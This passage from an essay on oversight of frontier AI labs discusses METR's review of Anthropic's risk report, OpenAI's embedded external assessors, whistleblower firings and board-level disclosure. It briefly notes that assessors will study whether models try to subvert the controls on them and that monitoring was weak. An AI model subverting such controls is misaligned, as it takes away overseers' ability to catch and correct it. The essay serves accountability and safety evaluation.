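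Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

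Those criticisms would be fair if METR were a regulator, but it has done better as a source of information. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result. Reviewers who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published that conclusion.

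Neither of the two autumn reviews was about Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has headings in its misalignment section on monitoring, isolating models during tests and the review that precedes internal use, but none on what directors do. The next question is whether the board's safety and risk committee saw the withheld examples. If it did, it knew more than the public about the weak monitoring and should be able to show how it responded. If it saw only the public version, its members were as poorly informed as the public.

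### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors, who would work inside the company.

Their assignments differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's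 own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

The terms determine how much the public will learn.

- **Attestation.** Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.
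- **Disputes.** Transluce takes disagreements over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It can also go to the committee directly.
- **Publication.** OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The SSC receives the full findings.

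Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

The attestation rule is reasonable for rumours, because an employee may be mistaken. It works badly for board oversight, where the best evidence might be a researcher's remark that nobody told the committee about a failed test. The restriction on internal models is a bigger problem, because the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models and the public might not learn about similar weaknesses in future ones.

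Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that a hacker could exploit, but less sense for a governance failure, such as a committee learning of an incident late, because outsiders could not exploit it.

Critics think the access falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to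 other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

None of the four assignments covers the board, but the arrangement gives the SSC a written account of the company's safety work from people who do not report to its managers, which the committee may not have had before. One test of OpenAI's next disclosure is whether it states when the committee received each report and what the committee asked the company to change. Extending the assessments to the SSC itself would be awkward under the current terms, because the assessors would have to raise any dispute about access with the committee they were examining.

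### Regulators, employees and witnesses

Regulators such as the EU's AI Office and California's attorney general have stronger powers than outsiders whom a company invites in. But most of what regulators learn stays confidential, and a company may resist them, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. Readers can at least ask a company whether any regulator has examined its board's role, and when.

Employees often know about a problem first. They rarely attend board meetings, but they can reveal that a warning never left their team if they feel safe enough to speak. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including one who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC and two other bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns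 and work with outside experts. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the three researchers deny being the source of a leak to the press. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the case as a warning against self-regulation.

The letter matters for judging the committee, whoever is right about the firings. If employees stop talking to outside evaluators, the reports that reach the SSC will be less complete, and the committee may not notice. A good disclosure would state whether the committee replied to the letter and whether it spoke to the staff concerned.

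Court testimony can reveal confidential information about oversight, as it did when the SSC's chair described the committee's delays. But it isn't a dependable way to verify disclosures, because it requires a lawsuit and witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask. In *Musk v. Altman*, the lawyers were arguing about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

### What an unverified statement is worth

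Nobody appears to have independently checked any frontier developer's account of its board. A sceptic could therefore call all such disclosure worthless, because a dishonest company can write whatever it likes and get as much credit as an honest one.

A false statement can be expensive. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after the 737 MAX crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. Securities law now applies to Anthropic as well as Alphabet, and California penalises large AI developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

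A statement can also be tested later. Calhoun's account of Boeing's board was specific enough for the records to contradict it. American courts tend to treat general assurances, such as a claim that the board takes safety very seriously, as too vague for investors to rely on, so the threat of liability does little to discourage them.

The sceptic's objection therefore applies mainly to vague disclosures. When Wexcombe publishes the claim that its committee received certain test results on 3 March, the claim is unverified. But the company's staff know whether it is true, and any auditor, regulator or shareholder who later obtained the committee's papers would know too.
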